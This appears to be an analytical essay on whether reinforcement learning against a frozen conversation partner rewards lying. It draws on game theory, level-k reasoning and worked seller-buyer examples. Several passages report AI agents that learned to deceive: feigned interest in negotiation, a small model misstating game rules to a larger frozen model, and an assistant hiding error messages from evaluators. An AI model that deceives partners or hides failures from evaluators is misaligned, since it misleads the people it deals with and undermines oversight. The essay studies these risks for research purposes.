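# Whether a frozen training partner is equivalent to a level-0 receiver

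## Sender-receiver games and levels of reasoning

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to get results in conversation, such as closing a sale or satisfying a customer. The conversation partner is commonly a second language model that does not learn. The question is whether training against such a partner rewards the same behaviour as playing against a receiver who believes whatever it hears, like the "level-0" receiver of behavioural game theory. If so, the training rewards lying whenever a lie gets a better result.

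In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so that replies which led to high rewards become more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a good reply, because over many thousands of conversations it usually produces one by chance.

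A *frozen partner* is a model whose weights stay fixed while another model trains in conversation with it. It still reacts to what the learner writes, and it may react differently to the same conversation because language models pick their words partly by chance. Its *response rule*, the mapping from the conversation so far to the probabilities of its next actions, stays fixed. The nearest established term is "behavioral type", which the glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as a player who has to follow a given strategy.

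### Cheap talk and equilibrium

Economists model this kind of situation as a game between a *sender* and a *receiver*. In the notation of Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, nature draws a state θ with probability P(θ), the sender observes θ and sends a message m, and the receiver observes m and makes a decision y. The message is *cheap talk* if neither player's payoff depends directly on m. Such a message binds neither player and affects their payoffs only through y.

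A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player, and an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Because the sender knows more than the receiver, Sobel also requires the receiver to use Bayes's rule, wherever it applies, to form beliefs about the state from the message and the sender's strategy. Unlike a naive receiver, an equilibrium receiver therefore interprets each message by considering in which states the sender would have sent it.

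How much a message can convey in equilibrium depends on how far the players' interests agree. If they agree completely, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as "babbling", where the message is unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives both results. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases in between. In their model, the sender observes a point on a scale and, in equilibrium, divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval the point lies in. The sender can convey more information when the two players' preferences are closer.

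### A seller and a buyer

A small example shows what changes when the receiver is naive. A product is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. The seller knows which it is, says "good" or "bad", and earns 1 for a sale regardless of quality. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good product, loses 1 from buying a bad one, and gets 0 by refusing.

If the buyer thinks the product is good with probability p, the expected payoff from buying is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. A buyer who knows only the prior of 0.4 has an expected payoff of −0.2 from buying, and so refuses.

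Honest talk cannot rescue the sale. If the seller tells the truth and the buyer knows it, the buyer purchases after "good" and refuses after "bad". A seller with a bad product then earns 0 by admitting it and 1 by saying "good", so honesty is not a best response. Once sellers say "good" in both cases, the word carries no information, so the buyer again expects −0.2 from buying and refuses.

No subtler arrangement gets round this. Averaged over the messages the seller actually sends, the buyer's estimate of p has to come out at 0.4. At least one of those messages must therefore leave the estimate at 0.4 or lower, and that message sells nothing. The seller wants a sale in either state, and so would send it only if no other message sold either. Hence in every equilibrium no message produces a sale, and both players earn 0. (A message can still correlate faintly with quality, since a seller who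 cannot sell has no reason to prefer one word to the other. The correlation is never strong enough to change what the buyer does.)

Both players gain when a good product is sold, and each would earn 0.4 if the seller were forced to be honest. The trouble is that the seller's preferences do not depend on the product's quality, a situation that MIT OpenCourseWare lists separately from opposed interests. It also matters that the seller faces no penalty for lying and makes only one sale. In the disclosure game, a variant Sobel describes, a false claim incurs a penalty K. In the example, any K above 1 would make honesty the seller's better choice, and the buyer would again have reason to heed "good". Repeated dealings can also encourage honesty. In a 1985 model of Sobel's, summarised in Crawford's *Deceived while Rational?* (2019), even a hostile sender tells the truth for a while to build a reputation,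 which it later exploits with one important lie.

Now put in a buyer who believes every message, purchasing after "good" and refusing after "bad". The seller has four simple strategies against this buyer:

| Seller's strategy | Seller's average earnings | Buyer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | −0.2 |
| Always say "bad" | 0 | 0 |
| Say the opposite of the truth | 0.6 | −0.6 |

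The seller's best response is to always say "good". This earns 0.6 more than honesty, all of it from lying about bad products. The buyer loses 0.2 on average, but loses 1 each time the product is bad.

In this game, a response rule is a pair of probabilities, those of buying after "good" and after "bad". The believing buyer's pair is (1, 0) and the equilibrium buyer's is (0, 0).

Sobel calls a message a lie if its accepted meaning is false in the state the sender has observed, regardless of how the receiver interprets it. A message deceives if the sender expects it to leave the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. A seller who always says "good" lies 60 per cent of the time to either buyer, but these lies deceive only the believing buyer, not the equilibrium buyer.

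### The level-k ladder

In equilibrium, each player has a correct view of the other's strategy, which in turn depends on the other's view of theirs. Experiments suggest that most people reason more simply than this when they play an unfamiliar game, and the *level-k model* describes how. It goes back to work by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson and by Rosemarie Nagel in the mid-1990s. As Crawford presents it, a player starts from a naive picture of how others behave, called level 0, and adjusts it in a small number of steps. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 are rational in the ordinary sense and can be wrong only about what the other player will do.

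Crawford illustrates the ladder with a laboratory game by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer. The state is a whole number from 1 to 5. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the state, and the sender wants an action higher than that by an amount b. A level-0 sender reports the state as it is, and a level-0 receiver takes the report at face value. Say the state is 2 and b is 1. A level-1 sender expects a believing receiver and reports 3, to get the action 3. A receiver who sees through this subtracts 1 and chooses 2. A level-2 sender, expecting the subtraction, reports 4, and the next receiver up subtracts 2. Each rung adds one more dose of exaggeration or discount, until the scale runs out at 5. (Human subjects in this game were both more truthful and more credulous than any equilibrium predicts.)

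With only two messages and a buyer who starts out unwilling, there are fewer levels of reasoning to work through. The level-0 seller tells the truth and the level-0 buyer believes it. The level-1 seller best-responds to that buyer by always saying "good". A buyer who best-responds to *that* seller refuses on hearing "good", since the message adds nothing to the prior. It is less obvious how this buyer should respond to "bad", because it expects the seller never to say it. Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, give a rule for unexpected messages, although they study messages about intended actions rather than quality. Under their rule, the receiver attributes the message to the nearest lower level that would send it. Here that is the truthful level-0 seller, so the buyer takes "bad" as true and refuses again.

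At the next level, a seller facing a buyer who refuses everything earns 0 whatever it says. Ellingsen and Östling assume that a player with nothing to gain either way tells the truth, so the seller is honest again. A buyer who best-responds to an honest seller believes every word, which returns the reasoning to where it began. A higher-level buyer is therefore not always more suspicious or harder to lie to.

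A receiver's level depends partly on the numbering convention. The level-0 receiver believes every message by definition, but believing every message is also the best response to a truthful sender. If each level best-responds to the level below it on the other side, the level-1 buyer responds to the truthful level-0 seller and so also believes everything, and the buyer who refuses everything is at level 2. In other presentations, the level-1 receiver best-responds to the level-1 sender, so the buyer who refuses everything is at level 1.

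Both counts appear in the same lecture by Crawford. The five-state game uses the second, while the first fits an episode that the lecture takes from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The general Kongming waits in ambush on one of two roads and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy, Cao Cao, takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. Crawford suggests that Cao Cao was at level 2, expecting a lie, and Kongming was at level 3, telling the truth because he expected Cao Cao to disbelieve it. Calling a receiver "level 1" is therefore ambiguous, and it is safer to say what the receiver does with a message.

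Level-k reasoning is meant for first encounters. Crawford remarks that even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium given enough repetition under stable conditions. Reinforcement learning supplies the repetition, but with a frozen partner only one side adapts. Nothing drives the pair towards equilibrium, because the partner never revises its response rule when the learner starts to exploit it. Training instead pushes the learner towards a best response to whatever the partner does. If the partner is the believing buyer, that best response is the level-1 seller's strategy. The level describes only the strategy, not how the player came by it, and the learner can find this strategy by trial and error without any picture of the buyer's mind.

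### What level 0 means

Economists do not agree on what a level-0 player does. In games without communication, they usually assume that the player chooses each available action with equal probability. In games with messages, they variously assume a random player, a truthful sender or a credulous receiver.

Crawford prefers the last two, each for its own role, on psychological grounds. When people hear a message, even from an enemy, they first work out what it literally says and only then ask why the speaker said it. Reasoning therefore naturally starts from literal meaning, as it already did in Crawford's 2003 model of lying between opponents.

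Ellingsen and Östling's level-0 player is closer to the random player. It knows which moves are available but not how they lead to payoffs. As a receiver, it picks an action at random and keeps it whatever message it receives, because knowing another player's plans is of little use to someone who does not understand the game. As a sender, it is indifferent between messages, so it tells the truth under the tie-breaking rule. The level-1 receiver is the first to believe messages, because it takes them to come from a truthful level-0 sender.

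Ellingsen and Östling call the two definitions behaviourally similar, despite their apparent differences, provided that level-0 players exist only in the minds of level-1 players. This is a common assumption about human subjects. Crawford likewise describes level 0, in another class of games, as a player's naive model of others rather than an actual player.

A frozen partner breaks the condition because it actually exists, the learner talks to it, and its answers determine the reward. Suppose it were a level-0 buyer of the random kind, who purchases half the time regardless of the message. Every strategy in the table above would then earn the seller 0.5, so training would not favour lying over honesty. The claim that a frozen partner teaches lying because it is "level 0" therefore depends on defining level 0 as credulous rather than random.

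A buyer who is credulous by nature is level 0, and one who believes the seller because it thinks the seller is honest is level 1. The remaining ambiguity between them does not matter in this game, because both buy after "good" and refuse after "bad". They have the same response rule, (1, 0), so a seller who learns only whether the product sold cannot tell them apart.

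## The case that training against a frozen partner amounts to facing a naive receiver

Training pushes the learner towards a best response to the frozen partner's response rule, regardless of what produces that rule. If the partner acts on what the learner tells it, a false claim can get a higher reward than a true one. Because the partner is frozen, being deceived in one conversation doesn't make it less trusting in the next. A naive receiver would reward the same claims, so on this argument the learner should end up with the same strategy, including any lies.

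No published author makes this case in full, so this section reconstructs it from three works: the method for training level-k players in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Wolpert and colleagues, 2012), the analysis of misled human evaluators in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), and the negotiation experiment in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017).

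### Reducing the game to a decision problem

Lee and colleagues wanted to predict how people would behave during a cyber attack on a power grid. They wrote simple level-0 strategies for the attacker and the defender by hand, then used reinforcement learning to find a best response to each. They point out that, to a player at one level, an opponent at the level below is identical to a chance event because its probabilities are already fixed. The opponent becomes part of the environment, and the player faces an ordinary single-player decision problem.

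In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) reduce the game to a single-agent problem by averaging over the opponents' possible actions, weighting each by its probability under their fixed strategy. The next situation and the reward then depend only on the current situation and the learner's own action. In a conversation, the situation is everything said so far.

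For a game with a single message, the quantity that training tries to maximise is

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_m π(m | θ) Σ_y ρ(y | m) u(θ, y)

where π(m | θ) is the probability that the learner sends message m in state θ, ρ(y | m) is the partner's response rule, and u is the learner's payoff. Training changes π and leaves ρ alone. A strategy that maximises J is, by definition, a best response to ρ. The partner's beliefs and its level of reasoning do not appear in the formula. They matter only through their effect on ρ.

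In the seller-buyer example, let the buyer purchase with probability g after "good" and b after "bad". Let h be the probability that the seller says "good" about a good product, and f the probability that it says so, falsely, about a bad one. The objective becomes

J = b + (g − b)(0.4h + 0.6f)

For the believing buyer, g is 1 and b is 0, so J is 0.4h + 0.6f. J reaches its maximum of 1 when h and f are both 1, which means always saying "good".

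The formula also shows that lying about bad products increases the seller's reward whenever g is larger than b, so the buyer needn't be completely credulous. If the buyer buys 60 per cent of the time after "good" and 50 per cent after "bad", always saying "good" is still the best response, though it earns only 0.06 more than honesty. When g and b are equal, as with a buyer who acts at random or refuses everything, the seller's words don't affect its reward.

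### The missing reaction

In equilibrium, g and b depend on how the seller behaves, because the buyer responds to it. Suppose the seller always says "good" about good products and lies about a fraction f of bad ones, and the buyer knows f. On hearing "good", the buyer puts the chance of a good product at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6f), which is above one half as long as f is below two-thirds. As f rises towards two-thirds, the seller's earnings rise from 0.4 towards 0.8. Past two-thirds, the buyer stops buying and the seller's earnings fall to 0. A frozen believer keeps buying however often the seller lies, so the seller's earnings keep rising with f, to 1.

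Lang and colleagues prove a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the comparisons determine the reward. Their evaluator sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. That belief depends on what the evaluator sees, not on the strategy of the model in training. In one of their examples, an assistant installing software can hide error messages, and an evaluator who takes a clean log as a good sign rewards the assistant for hiding them.

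Training then maximises how good the outcome looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same observations, a resulting strategy that falls short of the truly best one makes outcomes look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or both. The gap between appearance and reality disappears if the evaluator knows the model's exact strategy and reasons perfectly about it, a case they call unrealistic. The frozen buyer also lacks this knowledge. The parallel is incomplete because their assistant misleads by controlling what the evaluator sees, and they don't cover cases where it tells the evaluator something false.

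A partner that did react would take away the lasting profit from a habit of lying, but it would not necessarily teach honesty. A buyer who knows the seller's overall habits still can't tell which particular "good" is false, so each lie is profitable at the moment the seller tells it. A seller that adjusts to the reward from one conversation at a time may therefore keep lying more until sales collapse.

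Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a learner in this position. Their sender uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each message earns in each state. Their receiver knows the sender's current strategy in every round and best-responds to it. The game is a version of Crawford and Sobel's, in which the sender wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. They prove that no outcome is stable. In simulations, the sender used one message for all the highest states and kept inflating its reports of the lower ones, but the receiver kept correcting for the inflation, so it never worked for long. The messages stayed highly informative, and both players earned more than in the best equilibrium of the original game.

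Other results with learning partners are less favourable to communication. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) found that when both negotiators learned, self-interested agents could not make effective use of a cheap-talk channel whose symbols had no prior meaning, whereas prosocial agents could. A partner that learns can also be deceived. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) analyses opponents who respond to how often a player has taken each action. The player can behave one way for a while to shape their expectations, then switch and profit from their response, much like the hostile sender in Sobel's reputation model. Freezing the partner removes one obstacle to profitable lying and makes this preparation unnecessary.

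### Retraining the partner and the next rung

If training against a frozen level-0 partner produces a level-1 player, then freezing that player and training a new one against it should produce level 2. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) uses this method to simulate traffic. It produces a level-1 driver by training one driver among cars that all follow a fixed level-0 policy. It then gives those cars the level-1 policy and trains again.

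In the seller-buyer game, this recipe reproduces the ladder. A buyer who trains against the frozen level-1 seller learns to refuse, and a seller who then trains against that buyer sells nothing, whatever it says. Ellingsen and Östling's tie-breaking rule would then make the seller honest, but a model trained on reward alone has no such rule and may keep saying "good".

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, is the fullest early treatment of this kind of training. Its algorithm, policy-space response oracles, keeps a growing collection of strategies for each player. In each round, one player trains against fixed strategies drawn from the other players' collections, and the resulting strategy is added to its own. Lanctot and colleagues note that fixing the other players' strategies makes the environment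 *Markovian*, meaning that the present state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Any reinforcement learning method can then search for a best response.

The algorithm has a setting for how much weight the learner gives to each stored opponent. If all the weight goes to the opponent's most recent finished strategy, the result is iterated best response, the procedure in the traffic simulation. Lanctot and colleagues compare their method with the level-k model, and more closely with the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which a player responds to a mixture of all the levels below. They stress that they wanted strategies that work against many opponents, whereas behavioural economists want to predict what people do. They call a version of the algorithm that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel *deep cognitive hierarchies*.

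This work supports only half of the equivalence argument. Freezing the partner turns the learner's task into a search for a best response, but whether that response involves lying depends on the policy the partner had when its weights were frozen. Level 0 in deep cognitive hierarchies picks its actions uniformly at random, so it gives a level-1 sender no more reason to lie than the random buyer did. Lee and colleagues rejected random play as a model of trained grid operators and based their level-0 defender on knowledge of the job.

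Lanctot and colleagues also trained pairs of agents together in a laser-tag game, then swapped partners between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Rewards fell by between 34 and 72 per cent, depending on the map. With deep cognitive hierarchies, the loss was between 5.5 and 15 per cent. In two games that needed little coordination, swapping partners made almost no difference. The partners were learning too, so the experiment did not test frozen ones, but it shows how closely a strategy can fit the only partner it has trained with.

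### Why an imitator may be credulous

Developers usually want a frozen conversation partner to behave like a person rather than randomly, and the obvious way to do that is to train a model to imitate human conversations. The model learns which replies people gave to which messages, so its replies reflect how much those people trusted one another.

Suppose that the human sellers in the data lied about one bad product in ten, so that a product they called "good" was good 87 per cent of the time. Buyers were right to believe them, and a model that imitates those buyers will buy as they did. Suppose we then freeze the model and train a seller against it. Once the seller calls every product "good", only 40 per cent of those products are good, but the model will still buy as though the figure were 87, because the seller's training doesn't update it.

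On this account, the imitator is closer to the level-1 buyer than to one who is credulous by nature, though the learner's reward is the same either way. The account requires that the data contain mostly honest speech. Lewis and colleagues report that their users were generally honest, so a deceptive message is likely to have a low probability under their imitation model, though it may achieve a high reward. They did not measure how readily the listeners believed what they heard, so it is plausible but not established that their imitator learned to be credulous from honest speech.

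### Negotiating with a fixed imitator

The experiment by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech is the classic case of a language agent trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen partner. Two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items that total 10 points for the whole set. Both get 0 if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 such negotiations between people and trained a small recurrent network, an older type of model than today's large language models, to imitate them. The imitator wrote fluent English but compromised too easily.

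They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning in conversation with another copy whose weights stayed fixed. They fixed those weights because the messages drifted away from human language when both copies learned, not for any game-theoretic reason. To limit the same drift, they also gave the learner one round of imitation training after every four reinforcement learning updates.

They also tested a planning method in which the agent drafts ten candidate messages before each turn, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the one with the best average result. The table gives the agent's average score first and its partner's second. Failed negotiations count as 0.

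| Agent | Against the frozen imitator | Deals reached | Against humans | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

After reinforcement learning, the agent clearly beat the imitator it had previously only matched. With humans, it scored slightly lower than the agent trained by imitation alone, averaging 4.3 points instead of 4.7, mainly because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. When there was a deal, it averaged 6.4 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation-only agent.

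Lewis and colleagues attribute the failed deals to the agents' stubbornness. The agents that learned or planned for reward tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitator gave in to this more readily than people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. This fits the claim that training finds a best response to one fixed response rule. It is weak evidence about lying, because repeating a demand deceives nobody, and a person may walk out without having caught the agent in a falsehood.

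Separately, the researchers found "numerous cases" of deception, in which an agent first showed interest in an item worth nothing to it and later gave the item up as if making a concession. No one had programmed this tactic. In their example, two hats are worth 5 points each to the agent and everything else is worth 0. The agent asks for everything except the ball. When the human resists, it says that it needs the hats and offers the rest. It gets the full 10 points and the human gets 6.

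The example has weaknesses as support for the equivalence argument. Lewis and colleagues do not count the cases or say how often the imitation-only agent did the same thing. The agent in the printed dialogue used both reinforcement learning and planning, so the feint may come more from planning than from reinforcement learning. The agent also never states a falsehood. Its request for worthless books may create a false impression, but it isn't a lie in Sobel's sense.

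*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case of lying. Two players divide coins over several rounds. In each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each, then both submit the number of coins they want. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes misstated the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the other player should ask for less, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

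When two copies learned against each other in the same game, the result was different. They reported their hands honestly and then each demanded all the coins. The level-k analysis offers an explanation: a partner that takes everything regardless leaves nothing for a lie to gain. The comparison is not a controlled one, since the partners differed in size and training as well as in whether they learned. Still, the false claims appeared with the partner that accepted them and could not adapt. (A frozen partner that punished greed taught the learner to cooperate, so fixed weights alone do not invite exploitation.)

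### From maximising reward to a best response

The argument assumes that because training raises reward, it finds a best response, which is only approximately true. Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses search and reinforcement learning to approximate them. The method converged to the exact answer in small games, and in large ones it learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But as the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains, an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on what a player could gain. A profitable lie may therefore exist even if the trained model doesn't lie.

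Training can also settle on a *local optimum*, a strategy that no small change improves even though a very different one would earn more. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) describes an agent that settled too early in the book-hat-ball game. It started with very little variety in its behaviour, explored too little and stopped at a reward of 4.23, while a version that started with more variety reached 7.27.

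The same experiments show that agents can earn close to the maximum reward against a frozen partner through very different behaviour, so the reward doesn't show whether an agent lies, nags or bargains well. An agent trained word by word reached 7.61 with five distinct messages across all test scenarios, mostly insisting on the hat and the balls until the simulated partner yielded. The agent that scored 7.27 used 202 distinct messages and several recognisable strategies.

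Developers often hold the learner back on purpose. A common objective, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) analyses, subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the starting model's. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference. The strategy that maximises the objective multiplies the starting probability of each message by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

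If a starting model that calls 1 per cent of bad products "good" is trained against the believing buyer, the best strategy under the penalty depends on β. With β at 1, it calls about 2.7 per cent of bad products "good". That share rises to about 60 per cent with β at 0.2 and 99.6 per cent with β at 0.1. An honest starting model therefore restrains lying under a heavy penalty but has little effect under a light one. When the buyer refuses everything, all messages earn the same reward, so the penalty makes it best to keep the starting model's habits, honest or not. Many developers now omit the penalty, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent works that report better performance with β set to 0.

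Even without a penalty, a lie can't be rewarded until the learner tells it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches 0, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the starting model can produce at all. Language models give almost every sentence some tiny probability, so the practical limit is the number of samples. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) uses the term *empirical support* for the solutions a model produces in a finite number of attempts. Suppose about 600 of 1,000 conversations involve bad products. A model that lies in 1 per cent of those 600 will tell around six lies, and against the believing buyer each one makes a sale that honesty would have lost. If it lies in only one in a million such conversations, the chance of even one lie is about 1 in 1,700. Training can still reach a rare lie in stages if exaggeration brings a little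 reward and reinforcing it makes the bolder claim more likely.

These limits weaken the equivalence argument more for elaborate schemes than for short, familiar lies that bring an immediate gain. A model that has read human sales talk will eventually try calling a bad product good, which takes only one changed word. A feint that helps only several turns later is harder to find by chance.

### Acting as if the receiver were naive

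A learner that does find the lie behaves like a level-1 sender, but it need not expect anyone to believe the lie. Lee and colleagues, who model people, likewise define a level-k player as one who acts "as though" the others were one level down. They do not claim that humans really think this way.

Lewis and colleagues describe deceit as a complex skill that requires a hypothesis about the other agent's beliefs, but their training method required no such hypothesis. An agent could learn to feign interest in books because asking for them first tended to end in a good deal. The agent may still have had beliefs about its partner, though the reward didn't depend on them. The same is true of a large language model, which may well have such beliefs before this training begins because it has already been trained on a lot of text about gullible people.

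Two sellers trained against the believing buyer may both learn to say "good", but for different reasons. One says it out of fixed habit, while the other keeps track of what buyers are likely to believe and says it because this buyer will fall for it. Their conversations with the training partner and their rewards are identical, so training does not favor either one. If they then meet a buyer who announces that an engineer has already inspected the product, the first seller will still say "good", but the second may tell the truth.

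## The case that a fixed partner need not be naive

A fixed partner does not change between training conversations. Whether it is naive depends on its response rule, and freezing it preserves whatever rule it already had. A frozen partner can therefore have any level of sophistication, just as a chess program whose weights no longer change can still beat almost everyone who plays it. If the partner is suspicious, training pushes the learner towards a best response to suspicion, one step above the partner.

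No published author makes this case in full. This reconstruction takes the levels from Crawford's 2003 paper *Lying for Strategic Advantage*. The account of what a fixed rule can achieve comes from economists who study receivers that commit in advance.

### Believers and Inverters

In Crawford's paper, an attacker picks one of two targets and a defender picks one to guard. Before they choose, the attacker announces a target by cheap talk. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. In equilibrium, the defender gains nothing by responding to this message. Crawford (2009) explains in *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models of Strategic Thinking* that if the defender did gain, the attacker would lose and would prefer to say something uninformative. Armies nevertheless go to great trouble to mislead each other, and sometimes they succeed.

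To explain this, Crawford assumes that many players reason only a few steps ahead:

| Step | Sender | What the sender does | Receiver | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | W0, credible | Tells the truth | S0, credulous | Believes |
| 1 | W1, wily | Lies | S1, sceptical | Inverts |
| 2 | W2 | Tells the truth | S2 | Believes |
| 3 | W3 | Lies | S3 | Inverts |

From W1 on, each sender best-responds to the receiver one level below it, and each receiver best-responds to the sender at its own level. There are only two targets, so a defender who thinks the announcement is a lie guards the target that wasn't announced. Receivers at every level therefore behave in one of two ways, and Crawford calls them Believers and Inverters.

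Extra sophistication can therefore backfire. A W1 sender fools an S0 receiver by lying. A W2 sender expects an Inverter, so it announces its real target, and the S0 receiver believes it and waits there. W2 is two steps ahead of S0, yet it fails as completely as W1 does against S1, where the sender has no lead.

A learner with a frozen partner is unlikely to settle on that mistake, because it brings no reward. The learner learns to lie to a frozen S0 and to tell the truth to a frozen S1. The truth-telling is no sign of good intentions, since it is rewarded only because S1 disbelieves it. Crawford's lectures describe Kongming's campfires, which Cao Cao took for a bluff, as a "deceptively truthful message".

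### Choosing whom to fool on D-Day

Crawford's main example is the Allied invasion of France in June 1944. The Allies faked preparations to land at Calais, the easier crossing, and landed in Normandy. Suppose an unopposed landing is worth 1 in Normandy and 1.5 at Calais, and a landing where the Germans are waiting is worth 0. In the equilibrium without messages, the Allies choose Calais 40 per cent of the time, the Germans guard it 60 per cent of the time, and the Allies earn 0.6 on average.

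Crawford adds *sophisticated* players, who know how common each type is and best-respond to the mixture. The wily senders all expect to fool the defender, some by lying and some by telling the truth, so they all attack Calais, where success is worth more. If most attackers are wily, a sophisticated German commander ignores the announcement and guards Calais, which leaves Normandy open to a sophisticated Allied commander.

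The commander still has to choose an announcement. Believers guard Calais if they hear "Calais", and Inverters guard it if they hear "Normandy", so the commander says whichever fools the larger group. Suppose that 30 per cent of German commanders are sophisticated, 50 per cent are Believers and 20 per cent are Inverters. Announcing Calais and landing in Normandy succeeds against the first two groups and earns 0.8. Announcing Normandy and landing at Calais succeeds only against the Believers and earns 0.75, even though Calais is the bigger prize. The sophisticated German loses to the better plan despite judging the odds correctly, since guarding Calais was the right bet against the usual attacker.

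When sophisticated players are common on both sides, they protect the naive ones completely. The Germans as a group then guard Calais 60 per cent of the time after either announcement. If 30 per cent of them are Believers and 20 per cent are Inverters, the sophisticated half add 30 points to the Believers' 30 after "Calais" and 40 points to the Inverters' 20 after "Normandy". Every combination of announcement and landing then earns the Allies 0.6, so they gain nothing by targeting the Believers. This also requires at least 60 per cent of the Allied commanders to be sophisticated, because all the wily ones attack Calais and only 40 per cent of attacks go there in equilibrium.

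A learner in training is in much the same position as the sophisticated commander, except that it learns the odds from its rewards. But a single frozen partner has no sophisticated receivers alongside it to offset its mistakes. It is safe from exploitation only if its response rule already uses the equilibrium probabilities.

### Other buyers for the same seller

Suppose the frozen buyer in the seller-buyer example is an Inverter, who refuses after "good" and buys after "bad". The seller's best response is always to say "bad", which sells everything and earns 1, while honesty would earn 0.6. The seller now lies only about the good products. Those lies do no harm and are not deception in Sobel's terms, because the buyer ends up with a correct belief. The harm and the deception come from the true statements, since an accurate "bad" persuades this buyer to take a bad product.

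The Inverter does not appear at any level of this game's ladder. A defender who distrusts "Calais" has a reason to guard Normandy, but a buyer who distrusts "good" only returns to the prior of 0.4. Inverting is right only against a seller who says the opposite of the truth, and no seller profits from doing that unless the buyer ignores the words. A network used as a frozen partner can still invert, because its responses needn't be a best response to anyone.

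A buyer who always refuses gives the seller nothing to learn from. Common training methods compare each conversation's reward with the average reward of similar conversations and reinforce whatever did better, so if every reward is 0, they reinforce nothing. Training with this buyer doesn't teach the seller to lie, but it also doesn't remove a habit of lying that the seller already had.

In this game, an equilibrium buyer also refuses everything. Richer games have equilibria in which the receiver does respond to messages, but a receiver frozen at its strategy from one of them makes an odd training partner. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that if the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, every message the sender uses in equilibrium must earn it the same amount, because otherwise it would drop the worse ones. Lipnowski and Ravid show in *Cheap Talk with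 Transparent Motives* (2018) that such a sender can persuade in equilibrium unless the receiver effectively has only two actions.

Wolitzky's lecture works through an example of theirs that translates easily into a shop. Half the customers need a cheap product and half an expensive one, and only the salesperson knows which each customer needs. The salesperson earns 1 point from selling the cheap product and 2 from selling the expensive one. The customer gains a third of a point from the right product and loses 1 from the wrong one, so will buy only if at least 75 per cent sure the product is right. In equilibrium, the salesperson recommends the expensive product to everyone who needs it and to a third of those who don't. The customer always buys the cheap product when it is recommended, but buys the expensive one only half the time.

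If a salesperson is trained against a frozen copy of that customer, either recommendation earns 1, so complete honesty, the equilibrium mixture and constant overselling all get the same reward. The customer's average payoff, however, is 0.25 under honesty, 0.11 under the mixture and −0.17 under constant overselling. In equilibrium, the salesperson's lying rate stays at one third because the customer would respond to more lying, which a frozen customer can't do.

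A sender can gain nothing by lying even when its partner is trusting. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, also in Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods whose values to the buyer are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller says which is better. A buyer who believes this expects the named good to be worth two-thirds, and buys it if that beats an alternative whose value only the buyer knows. This happens two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time without the message. If we freeze this trusting buyer, the seller is equally likely to make a sale whichever good it names, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

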